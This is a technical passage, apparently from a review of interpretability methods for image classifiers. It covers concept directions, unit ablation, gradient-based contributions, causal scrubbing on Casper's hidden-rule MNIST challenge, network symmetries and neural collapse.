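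A wheel always adds (2, 0), but channel 1 alone isn't enough to detect wheels, because it is 3 both for a dim picture with a wheel and for a bright picture without one. The linear classifier with the widest margin uses a multiple of (1, −1). This direction cancels the brightness, giving 0 without a wheel and 2 with one. If a class has weights (1, 2), adding a wheel raises its score by 2. But the derivative of the score along (1, −1) is 1 − 2 = −1, so under TCAV wheels would appear to count against the class.

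Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, call (1, −1) the decoding direction, which reads the concept, and (1, 0) the encoding direction, which writes it. They build on a model in which each activation vector is

$$x = \alpha s + \beta d,$$

where $s$ is the encoding direction, $\alpha$ is the strength of the concept, and $d$ is a distractor, here (1, 1) for brightness. A good decoding vector $w$ satisfies $w \cdot d = 0$ and $w \cdot s = 1$, so that $w \cdot x$ returns $\alpha$. The condition on $d$ is what tilts $w$ away from $s$.

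Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, estimate the encoding direction by subtracting the average activations without the concept from the average with it. In the table, this gives (4, 2) − (2, 2) = (2, 0), the correct direction. To test the estimate on real networks, they inserted artificial concepts, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and compared activations with and without them. The difference of averages was closer to the true change than the classifier's vector was in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, on three datasets. The classifier's vector was better at telling the two kinds of image apart, so a vector can detect a concept well and still be a poor estimate of the concept's effect.

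Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same vector in *FastCAV*, but they chose it for speed. They subtract the average of all the images from the average of the concept images, which is up to 63.6 times faster than training a classifier. When there are as many concept images as other images, the result points in the same direction as the difference of averages. They present its similarity to the classifier's vector as an advantage, and show that the two agree under assumptions that include activations varying equally in every direction. In the example, brightness violates that assumption, and the two vectors are 45 degrees apart. When the vectors disagree, the results of Pahde and colleagues suggest that the faster method's vector is better for measuring effects.

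The difference of averages can also mislead. If wheels nearly always appear on roads, it includes the road. Doumanoglou and colleagues address a related problem. A patch showing a car usually doesn't show a tree, so the strengths of the two concepts are linked. To address this, the researchers estimate each concept's encoding direction from how its strength varies among only the patches that contain it. On artificial data with three known concepts, this recovered the true directions. The same check isn't possible for photographs, because nobody knows the true directions.

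They then use both vectors to calculate how much a concept contributes to the class score at one position. The decoding vector measures how much of the concept is present, relative to a neutral baseline. The dot product of the encoding vector with the class weights gives the change in score per unit of the concept. The contribution is the product of these two numbers. In the wheel example, with a baseline of zero, the wheel raises the score by 2 × 1 = 2.

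### Removing units

Ablation, which sets a unit to zero, doesn't depend on a derivative.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed units one at a time from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of place. Removing a fifth-layer unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. Removing a unit for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the fifth layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

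The largest drop among 365 classes will look big partly by chance, but chance would also produce large gains, and the researchers found only slight ones. Their results also explain an earlier finding that units selective for one class matter little to overall accuracy. These units tend to matter a lot to a few classes, which has little effect on an average over 365. A unit's match to a labelled visual concept also predicted its largest drop, but less strongly than its selectivity for a class did.

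Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed groups of units from the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16, which has 512. They ranked the units by how much each one's removal hurt a given class on the training images, then tested the groups on new images. For a single class they measured accuracy at telling its images from all others, where guessing gives 50%. These are the results for "ski resort", in per cent:

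| Units removed | Ski resort against the rest | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| 4 most important | 64.0 | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| The other 492 | 77.7 | 2.1 |

The four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. The pattern held for other classes. Removing the 20 most important units for each class reduced accuracy to an average of 53.0%, while removing all the others lowered it by an average of only 3.6 points.

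This is strong evidence that the network's recognition of a ski resort depends on a few units in this layer. Overall accuracy fell by 0.7 points, but losing one of the 365 classes completely would lower it by at most 0.27, so accuracy on other classes must have fallen too, presumably ones with snow or mountains.

Removing a unit can show that the classifier relies on it, but not that the classifier relies on the concept in the unit's label. The "snow" unit might help to identify ski resorts because it responds to snow, or because it also responds weakly to something else that ski resorts have in common. Setting its activation to zero only where there is snow, and then only where there isn't, would help to separate these explanations. The 20 units also receive their inputs from all the earlier layers, so the experiment shows where the network represents the information that the classifier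 needs, but not how it computes that information.

### What to put in a unit's place

For some units, zero is far from the typical value. In the four-position example, channel 1 averages 2, and setting it to zero lowers the logit by 2. If the channel's average over all images is 1.8, replacing it with 1.8 lowers the logit by only 0.2. The first result measures how much the logit depends on the channel being active at all, and the second measures how much it depends on the channel's average in this image differing from its average over all images.

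A unit that is silent in most photographs, as a bed detector probably is, has an average activation close to zero, so replacing its activation with zero is nearly the same as replacing it with the average. The choice matters more for units that are always active. It also matters when a later unit responds to the absence of something. For example, setting a grass channel to zero signals to later layers that there is no grass, which is different from removing information about grass.

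Setting a channel to zero can also produce combinations of activations that no photograph would. In the brightness example, setting channel 1 to zero turns the bright wheel (5, 3) into (0, 3), which is unlike anything in the table. Subtracting the wheel's contribution, (2, 0), gives (3, 3), which is what a bright photograph without a wheel produces. Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest edits of this kind, which replace a concept's strength with its average in images that have the concept or in images that lack it. Causal scrubbing, which the next section describes, instead uses activations from other inputs.

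Setting 492 units to zero at once puts VGG-16 in a state that never occurred in training. That makes the 77.7% for ski resorts, reached with only 20 units, more impressive. The 2.1% for all classes is harder to interpret, because the lost information and the abnormal state could both have contributed.

### Contributions of hidden channels

A layer with 512 channels has $2^{512}$ possible groups, too many to test by removing each one in turn to find the important ones. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) introduced contribution decomposition (CODEC), which uses gradients to suggest which groups to test.

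It first applies integrated gradients to hidden channels. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the input changes gradually from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real photograph. The contribution of hidden activation $h_j$ to the output $y$ is

$$C_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial \alpha}\, d\alpha .$$

At each point on the path, the integrand is the sensitivity of the output to $h_j$ times the rate at which $h_j$ changes. Melander and colleagues approximate the integral with 10 steps. The contributions of all the units in a layer add up to the difference in $y$ between the photograph and the baseline, a property called completeness.

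The advantage over a single derivative is clearest when there is more evidence than it takes to reach the maximum output. Suppose two wheel channels $a$ and $b$ rise together from 0 to 2, and the logit is $a + b$, capped at 2.

| Measure | Channel $a$ | Channel $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient at the photograph | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 1 |
| Drop in the logit when only this channel is set to zero | 0 | 0 |

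At the photograph, the logit has reached its maximum, so its derivatives with respect to both channels are zero. Integrated gradients include the first half of the path, where each channel still raised the logit, and assign each channel 1 of the total of 2.

CODEC then groups channels that contribute together. For a ResNet-50, the researchers computed each channel's contributions to the highest logit for each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and summed them over positions, giving one number per channel and image. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the positive contributions. Each of its atoms, which they call modes, is a weighted set of channels. For comparison, they trained autoencoders on the activations, and these reconstructed the activations about as well as the first autoencoder reconstructed the contributions.

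In every layer, the contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than the activations. The contribution modes also matched ImageNet classes more closely than the activation modes did, especially in the middle layers. Some of that advantage comes from the choice of target, which is the logit of the class the network predicts. That class is usually the correct one, so the contributions contain information about the class before the autoencoder processes them.

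The removal tests are more convincing. For each class, Melander and colleagues found the mode that matched it best and removed the channels with the largest weights in that mode. They had to remove fewer channels to destroy recognition of the class when they used contribution modes than when they used activation modes. For "black widow", removing 2% of the channels in one layer greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. The contrast was even sharper in the later layers of a vision transformer, where removing the features with the largest weights in a class's activation mode hurt other classes more than the class itself.

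### Is a contribution causal?

Melander and colleagues call a contribution "a direct causal measure". This is partly justified, because a gradient is computed from the network's equations and so correctly describes the effect of a small intervention, unlike a correlation between activations and labels. If everything above the layer is linear and the baseline activation is zero, the contribution equals the drop in the logit when the channel is set to zero.

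In other cases, the contribution can differ from the effect of any intervention. Each wheel channel in the table has a contribution of 1, yet removing either one alone doesn't change the output, and removing both lowers it by 2. Giving each channel 1 is a reasonable way to divide the credit, but it's a convention, and a different baseline or path could give a different split.

It seems best to treat contributions as predictions about which interventions will matter. The removal tests supply the causal evidence. For ResNet-50, they show that the predictions are useful for groups of channels, but they don't confirm each individual contribution value. Because the autoencoder is trained only on positive contributions, its modes omit channels that suppress a class, although these can be just as important to the outcome.

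### Linking concepts across layers

All these tests measure effects on the output. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, also estimate how concepts in one layer affect concepts in the next. For a chosen class, they divide images into segments by clustering the activations in each layer, and then cluster the segments to get that layer's concepts. To link an earlier concept to a later one, they train a TCAV vector for the earlier concept and test whether a small step along it would move a segment's activations in the later layer closer to the later concept's centre. The strength of the link is the share of the later concept's segments for which this is true.

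In a VGG16, the graph for "tow truck" links wheels and patches of asphalt in one layer to "wheel on the road" in the next. In each of three networks, the number of concepts, averaged over ten classes, peaked roughly 30 to 40% of the way through, at about 20, and fell to about two in the last layer, typically the object and its background.

Kowal and colleagues subtracted a concept's centre from the activations in each of four layers. Accuracy fell faster than when they subtracted random directions. But a cluster centre also includes whatever most activation vectors in the layer have in common, and subtracting that could make the network worse at recognising any class. A fairer comparison would be to subtract the centre of a concept that belongs to an unrelated class. They also found that concepts with stronger paths to the class tended to produce higher logits when the network's input contained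 only their segments.

The links share TCAV's weaknesses, since they count only signs and use a vector trained for detection. Removing "wheel" from one layer and checking whether "wheel on the road" disappears from the next would test a link directly.

The graph might help explain errors. In one example, a ResNet-50 mistook a tricycle for a rickshaw, and most of the image's segments, including the one with the collapsible hood, were closer to concepts from the rickshaw graph. Kowal and colleagues write only that the hood and background may have caused the error. Covering the hood would be an easy way to test whether it contributed.

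### Building the concepts into the model

Every method described so far has to estimate how concepts affect a network that was not designed to use them. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by making the concepts part of the model. It inserts a sparse autoencoder between two layers and passes only the autoencoder's reconstruction to the later layers, so the earlier layers can affect the output only through the concepts.

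The other layers are B-cos layers, which have no biases and multiply each dot product by a power of the cosine between the input and the weights. Such a layer computes $\tilde W(x)\,x$, where the matrix $\tilde W(x)$ depends on the input $x$. A stack of these layers therefore also multiplies its input by a single input-dependent matrix, and each logit is exactly the sum of one contribution per concept. The same calculation traces a concept's activation back to the pixels.

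FaCT's accuracy on ImageNet was less than 3% below that of the same B-cos networks without autoencoders. All classes share the same concepts, which makes mistakes easier to investigate. When FaCT classified a basketball picture as volleyball, the concepts that contributed to both logits included balls, jerseys and bare limbs. In a study, 38 volunteers found the concepts much easier to interpret than the channels of a B-cos network.

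Even when contributions sum exactly to the output, a concept's contribution may not equal the effect of removing it. Take a B-cos unit with weights (1, 0) and input (3, 4). The dot product is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is their product, 1.8. The effective weights are (0.6, 0), so the first input contributes 1.8 and the second contributes 0. Setting the second input to zero raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3. The second input affects the output by changing the effective weights, and its contribution doesn't include that effect.

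Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore also tested the contributions by deleting concepts, starting with those that contributed most. The logit and the accuracy fell faster than when they ordered the concepts by older measures of importance. In an earlier layer, part of the sharp drop came from a few concepts that contribute to every decision. The drop was still faster than with the older measures when they did not delete these concepts, which makes it more likely that the contributions identify what matters for a particular class.

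FaCT can explain its own predictions this way, but someone with an ordinary ResNet would have to replace that network. Even in FaCT, the trace shows which concepts contributed and by how much, but not how the layers below turn pixels into a "jersey" activation. The matrix $\tilde W(x)$ summarizes that computation for a single image and changes from image to image.

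## A worked case: finding the hidden rule of a digit classifier

In February 2023, Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, set interpretability researchers a challenge to which he knew part of the answer. He invented a secret rule that gives about half of the MNIST digits the label 1 and the rest the label 0, trained a small convolutional network on these labels, and asked them to recover the rule. They had the network and the images but not the true labels. To win, they also had to explain how the network applies the rule.

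Casper thought that research of this kind had mostly succeeded on problems that were too easy or that researchers had picked to suit their methods. The people solving this problem had not chosen it. He gave them four hints: there are two labels, the network classifies 95.58% of test images correctly, the rule fits in one sentence, and a particular picture of a handwritten 1 may help.

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn started on the problem at a hackathon and had solved it by May. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, Heimersheim (writing as StefanHex, 2023) describes a network whose two convolutional layers, each followed by a ReLU and pooling, reduce an image to 400 numbers. The next layer computes 200 activations from all 400 numbers, and the last layer turns these activations into two logits.

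### From a V shape to a picture of a 1

With only two labels, the prediction depends on the difference between the two logits. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn therefore subtracted one label's last-layer weights from the other's, which left each of the 200 units with a single weight that gives the effect of its activation on the decision.

They then recorded the 200 activations for the MNIST images and used PCA to reduce them to two dimensions, which kept about 90% of the variation. The points formed a V, with the images labelled 0 at the corner and the images labelled 1 along the two arms.

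This suggests that two separate patterns can each make the network output 1, and that it outputs 0 when neither is present. The last layer's weights are consistent with this. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn multiplied each unit's weight by its typical activation and found that all the units with a noticeable effect pushed towards label 1. But the V does not identify the two patterns, since any two that seldom occur together could produce it.

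To find out, they used feature visualization, which generates an image that activates a unit or direction as strongly as possible. They first tried the directions of the arms and of the logit difference, but got no clear pictures. Single units were much easier to interpret. Most of the recognizable pictures showed either a 1 or a negative 1, with light and dark reversed. The units that produced a 1 contributed most to one arm of the V, and those that produced a negative 1 contributed most to the other.

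They next checked where particular images fell on the plot. The 1 from Casper's hint was the farthest point along one arm. The farthest image on the other arm was an ordinary 0. This did not help them at first, but it makes sense in hindsight because a 0 has its ink around the place where the stroke of a 1 would go. They then reversed light and dark in the hint image and ran it through the network, and the reversed image lay exactly in the direction of the second arm.

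### The formula

So far they had a description, "similar to this 1 or to its negative", but not a rule that assigns labels. They found one by trial and error. Let $x_i$ be the brightness of pixel $i$ in the image, from 0 to 255, and $t_i$ its brightness in the hint image, from 0 to 1. The score is

$$s(x) = \sum_i x_i\,(t_i - 0.5).$$

An image gets the label 0 if its score lies between −17,305 and −7,762, and the label 1 otherwise. About 17,000 images score above this band, 14,000 below it and 29,000 inside it. The formula gives the same label as the network for 96.2% of the images.

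Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had tuned the formula to match the labels, and a match is evidence only about the network's outputs. They also found that the score was closely related to each image's position along the first PCA direction. This is better evidence about the network's internals, because the score predicts a quantity inside the network as well as which side of a threshold an image falls on.

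Casper's actual rule uses the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between two images' pixels. As Casper, in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, later revealed, an image gets the label 1 if its distance from the hint image is small or large, and 0 if the distance is medium. This looks different from the formula but is almost the same rule. Take a template of four pixels, (1, 1, 0, 0), and images whose pixels are also 0 or 1:

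| Image | Score | L1 distance | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0), the template | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1), its negative | −1 | 4 | 1 |

The distance is 2 minus twice the score, so a middle band of scores is also a middle band of distances. The same relation holds for any template with only black and white pixels, with a different constant in place of the 2. It is approximate for handwritten digits, because they have some grey pixels at the edges of the strokes.

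### Removing each group of units

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn sorted the 200 units into 48 that detect the 1, 31 that detect its negative and 121 that do nothing useful. If this is right, removing the 48 units should matter only for images that resemble the 1, and removing the 31 only for images that resemble the negative.

Setting the 31 negative-1 units to zero instead made the network label nearly every image 1, as if they all contained the pattern. This happened because the group's contribution to the logit difference is below zero when the pattern is absent. Suppose the group contributes −3 when the pattern is absent and +4 when it detects the pattern, and the network answers 1 when the total is above −1. Setting the group to zero then raises the total for an image without the pattern from −3 to 0, which changes the answer to 1.

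(It is odd that the resting contribution was negative. The write-up lists a ReLU after these units, and ReLU outputs cannot be negative. Since the units push towards label 1, their contributions shouldn't be negative either. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn don't explain this.)

They fixed the problem by setting each unit to its lowest value on any image in the dataset, which stands for "nothing detected". The results then matched the prediction. For images nearer to the 1, removing the 48 units reduced agreement with the original labels to about 50%, while removing the 31 had almost no effect. For images nearer to the negative, the effects were reversed. Agreement of about 50% would be expected if the network now output 0 for every image, since roughly half of the images in each set originally had that label.

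This is strong evidence that each group has its own role. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposes another alternative to zero, the unit's most common value, which would be close to the minimum for a unit that is usually at rest.

### Causal scrubbing

Removing a group does not show that it responds only to the similarity score. Heimersheim tested this with causal scrubbing, a method that the AI safety organization Redwood Research published in 2022. An explanation of a network implies that certain activations are interchangeable. For example, if a unit only detects wheels, swapping its activation on one picture with a wheel for its activation on another should not affect the network's behaviour. Causal scrubbing simultaneously makes all the swaps that the explanation allows and measures how much of the network's behaviour is preserved.

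The test replaces the activations of parts that should be irrelevant under the explanation with their activations on a random input. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* argues that this is fairer than setting them to zero or their average, because it removes information about the current input but keeps the activations realistic.

For the digit network, the explanation allowed these swaps:

| Units | Current image | Activation comes from |
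|---|---|---|
| 121 unused units | Any | Any image |
| 48 units for the 1 | Score above the band | An image with a similar score |
| 48 units for the 1 | Score inside or below the band | Any image inside or below the band |
| 31 units for the negative | Score below the band | An image with a similar score |
| 31 units for the negative | Score inside or above the band | Any image inside or above the band |

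With all the swaps in place, the network kept 93 to 94% of its original labels. Heimersheim varied the allowed difference between two scores from 0.01% to 10%, and the share of unchanged labels fell below 93% only when he allowed differences of more than 1%. Allowing any difference is looser than the original method, which permits a swap only if two inputs are exactly equal under the explanation. Some tolerance is unavoidable for a continuous score because few images have exactly the same score.

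The 94% figure slightly overstates how good the explanation is. About half of the labels would stay the same if the whole layer's activations came from a random image, so the explanation accounts for roughly 88% of the gap between chance and perfect agreement. That is still a good result. When Redwood Research tested its own explanations of a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, they recovered between 72% and 88% of the performance, measured by the model's loss instead of its labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour. These scales are not quite comparable, and one of the researchers behind causal scrubbing later admitted to being confused about what its scores mean.

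*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* found that false explanations can pass when the swaps improve the network's performance on some inputs and worsen it on others, leaving the average unchanged. That can't have happened here, because Heimersheim counted every changed label against the explanation.

Causal scrubbing also cannot distinguish between properties that are correlated in the data, as Redwood Research acknowledges, and this weakness does apply here. The score is half the ink on the stroke of the 1 minus half the ink everywhere else. Most digits have much of their ink off that stroke, so images with a lot of ink probably tend to have low scores. Units that responded to total ink might therefore pass a good part of the same test. The feature visualizations are evidence against this, since a unit for total ink would not produce the shape of a 1. A blank image would be a useful further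 check on the formula. Its score is 0, well above the band, so the network should label it 1 even though it contains no 1.

### Casper's verdict

Casper called the solution thorough and "a clear win" for mechanistic interpretability, and singled out causal scrubbing as the most compelling evidence. He had expected the challenge to last longer, and several others had tried it and got stuck. He also stressed that this was a toy problem.

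Casper's main regret was including the picture of the 1, because it allowed one person to find the rule by playing with the network, without looking inside it. Outputs and a good hint were therefore enough to recover the rule, but they didn't show that the network applies it with two groups of units. A network could also compute the distance in one place and check whether it falls in the middle band. Casper is confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without the picture, but nobody can rerun the challenge to find out.

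The second half of the challenge is a reason not to generalize from this success. Casper had also trained a small transformer to label pairs of numbers by a more complicated rule. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how the transformer works but did not recover the rule, and argued that doing so was infeasible. The transformer seemed to label each pair by interpolating from nearby ones. Casper accepted this as a solution "with an asterisk" and took it as evidence that we should not expect to find a neat program inside every network.

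### The convolutional layers and the remaining errors

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn interpreted only the 400 weights in the last layer. They did not explain how the two convolutional layers and the 80,000 weights that follow them turn pixels into a detector for a 1. The swaps do not test this, because they treat everything from the image to the 200 activations as a single step. Two networks could build the same detectors in different ways, for example one by combining short pieces of stroke and the other by comparing the brightness of larger regions, and both would get the same score.

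Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, read the rule from weights alone, but they used their own network, trained on Casper's task. Its main layer multiplies pairs of weighted sums and has no ReLU, so they could rewrite the difference between the logits as a sum of squared terms, $\sum_i \lambda_i (v_i \cdot x)^2$, where each $v_i$ is a pattern that can be displayed as an image. One term was enough for the task. A square is large when the input strongly matches either the pattern or its negative, so a single term covers both the 1 and its negative. The method does not work on Casper's original network.

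Language models can now interpret some small networks directly from their raw weights. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of networks that play simple video games, and it named the game every time. But on three new games that they designed, it recovered where things are on the board but mostly missed how the game works, because it relied mainly on the input layer. Relying on the input layer would probably work badly for Casper's network, because its first-layer filters are too small to hold a picture of a whole 1.

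The network's mistakes also remain unexplained. The formula disagrees with the network on 3.8% of images, and scrubbing changes 6 or 7% of the network's labels. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn think it plausible that the 3.8% are the network's own errors, since it breaks Casper's rule on 4.4% of the test images. If so, the formula describes Casper's intended rule better than it describes what the network learned. Casper has since published the rule, so researchers could easily check whether the disagreements fall on images that the network gets wrong, and whether those images have scores near the thresholds of −17,305 and −7,762. Errors near the thresholds would suggest that the network computes the score slightly inaccurately, while errors elsewhere would mean that it also responds to something the formula leaves out.

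## What outputs and activations leave undetermined about the computation

Recording more outputs and activations might not have shown how the digit classifier builds its detectors, for reasons that apply to convolutional networks in general.

### Rescaling a channel

Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Dividing the weights and bias that feed a channel by 3 therefore divides its activations by 3. Tripling the weights that lead out of the channel then cancels the change, so every later activation and every logit stays the same for every possible image.

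The clusters can still change. Suppose a layer has one channel for wheels and one for grass, and four positions have the activation vectors (0, 0), (0, 3), (2, 0) and (2, 3). K-means with two clusters can split them by grass or by wheels, and it prefers the split with the smaller total squared distance, $J$:

| Split | $J$ before rescaling | $J$ after dividing the grass channel by 3 |
|---|---|---|
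| By grass | 4 | 4 |
| By wheels | 9 | 1 |

The best clusters separate grass from no grass before rescaling, and wheels from no wheels afterwards. The class scores at the four positions remain 0, −3, 2 and −1 because the class weights change too, for example from (1, −1) to (1, −3).

In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes of this kind are possible by looking for every invertible matrix that a network can apply just before its activation function and undo exactly just after it. For ReLU, these matrices can only reorder the channels and multiply each one by a positive number. Reordering does not affect distances, so only scaling can affect k-means. In a ResNet, layers joined by skip connections must all scale a channel by the same amount, so fewer changes are possible.

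If a layer has no activation function, its activations can be multiplied by any invertible matrix, including a rotation, without changing the network's outputs, as long as the next layer's weights are adjusted to compensate. An activation function rules out most of these matrices, which may explain why single channels often match concepts better than random mixtures of channels do. Bau and colleagues saw this difference when they rotated a layer of AlexNet. Godfrey and colleagues repeated the test on an ordinary ResNet-50 and on two networks without an activation function at the end of each block. Rotation reduced the number of interpretable units in the ordinary ResNet-50 but not in the other two networks, which had far fewer to begin with.

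Standardization removes the dependence on scale. Godfrey and colleagues divide each channel by its norm over the whole dataset, so a channel with activations three times as large is also divided by a number three times as large. In the example, this puts the four points at the corners of a square. Both splits then have the same $J$, so k-means favors neither. However, standardization also gives every channel equal weight, including any that later layers ignore.

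Multiplying each channel by the size of its outgoing weights would also remove the arbitrary scale. The grass channel would then range from 0 to 3 both before and after the change, and k-means would split by grass both times. This scaling seems better for studying function, but it requires the weights as well as the activations.

This argument has two good replies. First, the rescaled network still computes everything in the same way, only in different units. Second, training rarely leaves the scale free, because most networks are trained with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. If a channel's incoming and outgoing weights both have length 1, they add 2 to this sum. After the rescaling they add 1/9 + 9, or about 9.1, so training would push the weights back. The resulting scale is not arbitrary, but it reflects the penalty as well as the channel's role in the computation.

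Renumbering and scaling channels accounts for much of the difference between separately trained networks, but not all of it. Godfrey and colleagues trained pairs of small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and connected the early layers of one to the later layers of the other. When the connection could only renumber and scale channels, accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points at all but one of the layers they tried. Almost no accuracy was lost when the connection could mix channels freely.

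### Two ways to compute the same rule

Two networks can also reach the same outputs by different steps. Suppose the output should be 1 if an image contains a wheel or grass, but not both. Let $w$ and $g$ be 1 if the pattern is present and 0 if it is absent. Both of these networks follow the rule:

$$A:\ \max(0, w-g) + \max(0, g-w), \qquad B:\ \max(0, w+g) - 2\max(0, w+g-1).$$

| Image | Output of both | Hidden units of A | Hidden units of B |
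|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Wheel only | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Grass only | 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Both | 0 | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |

Suppose two networks respond to images that contain either a wheel or grass, but not to images that contain both or neither. Network A has one unit for a wheel without grass and one for grass without a wheel. Network B counts how many of the two patterns are present and cancels the result if both are. No test on these four kinds of image could distinguish the networks by their outputs.

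Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) make this point with the same rule, known as XOR, in *Representation biases*, and add that different solutions discard different information. In the example, A's hidden units cannot distinguish an image with both patterns from one with neither, and B's cannot distinguish a wheel from grass.

In this example, recorded activations distinguish the two computations, since the two hidden layers respond differently. The comparison is easy because each layer has only two units and we know what the inputs mean. In a layer with 512 channels, a researcher has to summarize the activations before comparing them, and the summary may leave out part of the computation.

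### Why clusters tend to follow easy features

Lampinen and colleagues describe a small network without convolutions that learned to classify its input by two properties, one easy (a linear function of the input) and one hard (a highly nonlinear function). It got both right on new inputs, and the last step was the same kind of linear classification for each. But in the layer before that step, the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance in the activations and the hard one for only about 5%.

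When the researchers plotted the activations along the directions with the most variance, the points clustered clearly by the easy property and showed little sign of the hard one. K-means would probably also group the points by the easy property, since it minimizes squared distances. Even single units that carried information about the hard property varied mostly with the easy one, so standardizing each channel would not be enough to fix the problem.

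The gap arises partly because networks tend to learn easy properties first. Training the network on the hard property beforehand reduced the gap but did not close it. The researchers report similar biases in convolutional networks.

The bias can also make two different networks look alike. By a common measure of similarity between activations, a network trained on both properties appeared very similar to one trained only on the easy property. The two networks do share the easy computation, but the measure misses the first network's computation of the other property.

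The best reply is that the easy property does affect the output, so a cluster based on it is incomplete rather than false. Interventions can confirm this, but Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually intervene on what their clustering has already found. If a property never shows up as a cluster, nobody tests it. They recommend describing the network's behaviour as completely as possible and checking whether the known features account for all of it. In their example, this check would soon show that the main clusters do not explain the answers about the hard property. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, it is much harder to know when the description is complete.

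### Neural collapse

Clusters can also result from the way a network was trained. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after a classifier already labels practically all of its training images correctly. They used seven image datasets and three families of convolutional networks, and found the same pattern in the last layer before the classifier:

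1. The activation vectors of each class shrink towards their average.
2. After subtracting the overall average, the class averages have equal lengths and are as far apart as possible. With $C$ classes, the cosine between any two approaches $-1/(C-1)$. For three classes, this means angles of 120 degrees.
3. The classifier's weight vectors point in the same directions as these centred class averages.
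4. The network's prediction becomes the class with the nearest average.

This is called neural collapse. Once it is complete, k-means with one cluster per class should recover the training labels almost perfectly, and a classifier based on cluster centres should match the network's predictions. Neural collapse may help explain why Gautam and colleagues could replace a network's classifier with cluster centres and lose almost no accuracy.

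The third property may also partly explain the poor match that Boubekki and Clemmensen found between class weights and images. Suppose the cluster centres from the earlier example, (3.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 2.5), were the averages of two classes. Subtracting the overall average, (2, 1.5), turns the first centre into (1.5, −1), and its cosine with the class weights (1, −1) rises from 0.6 to 0.98.

Neural collapse can happen regardless of what is in the images. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) derives it from a model that contains no images at all. The model treats each last-layer activation vector as a set of numbers that training can choose freely, and minimizes the usual classification loss plus a penalty on large weights and activations. If the classes are the same size and the layer has at least as many channels as there are classes, every best solution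 has the collapsed form. (ResNet-34 on ImageNet does not meet the second condition, since it has 512 channels and 1,000 classes.)

The same paper reports that neural collapse still occurred in a control experiment that trained real networks on random labels. Such a network memorizes its training images without learning what distinguishes a cat from a truck, yet its last-layer activations form tidy clusters. Tidy clusters of training images are therefore not evidence that a network has learned what distinguishes the classes.

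One reply is that neural collapse occurs mostly on training images. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022), a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not show it on test images. Clusters of new images are therefore more informative than clusters of training images, and preferable when both are available.

The other reply is that the collapse is incomplete. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 on the merged labels. The last layer formed five clusters, as expected, but each contained two smaller clusters that matched the original classes. A linear classifier trained using only these smaller clusters as labels was more than 93% accurate on the original ten classes, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all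 ten labels.

The reverse experiment randomly split each class into two. Partway through training, the activations formed 10 clusters, which matched the real classes. Later they formed 20, which matched the random labels. Clusters therefore reflect both the images and the labels, in proportions that depend on how long the network has trained.

These results are good evidence that activations contain more information than the labels require. They also support the original worry, because a researcher could easily mistake the two smaller clusters for something the classifier uses. The network with merged labels did not need to distinguish airplanes from dogs in its last layer, since both had the same correct answer, so the clusters may just be left over from differences between the pictures.

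Two kinds of control help to separate these explanations. If a cluster also appears in an untrained network, the images and the network's architecture are enough to produce it. For example, the clusters that Boubekki and colleagues took from an untrained vision transformer matched objects about as well as patches of similar colour did. If equally tidy clusters appear after training on random labels, the training objective is enough to produce them. Randomization tests for heatmaps follow the same logic. A cluster that fails such a control is not evidence of something the network learned, but it may still be relevant, because a trained network can use colour differences that an untrained one would also preserve.

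### How the network reached a state

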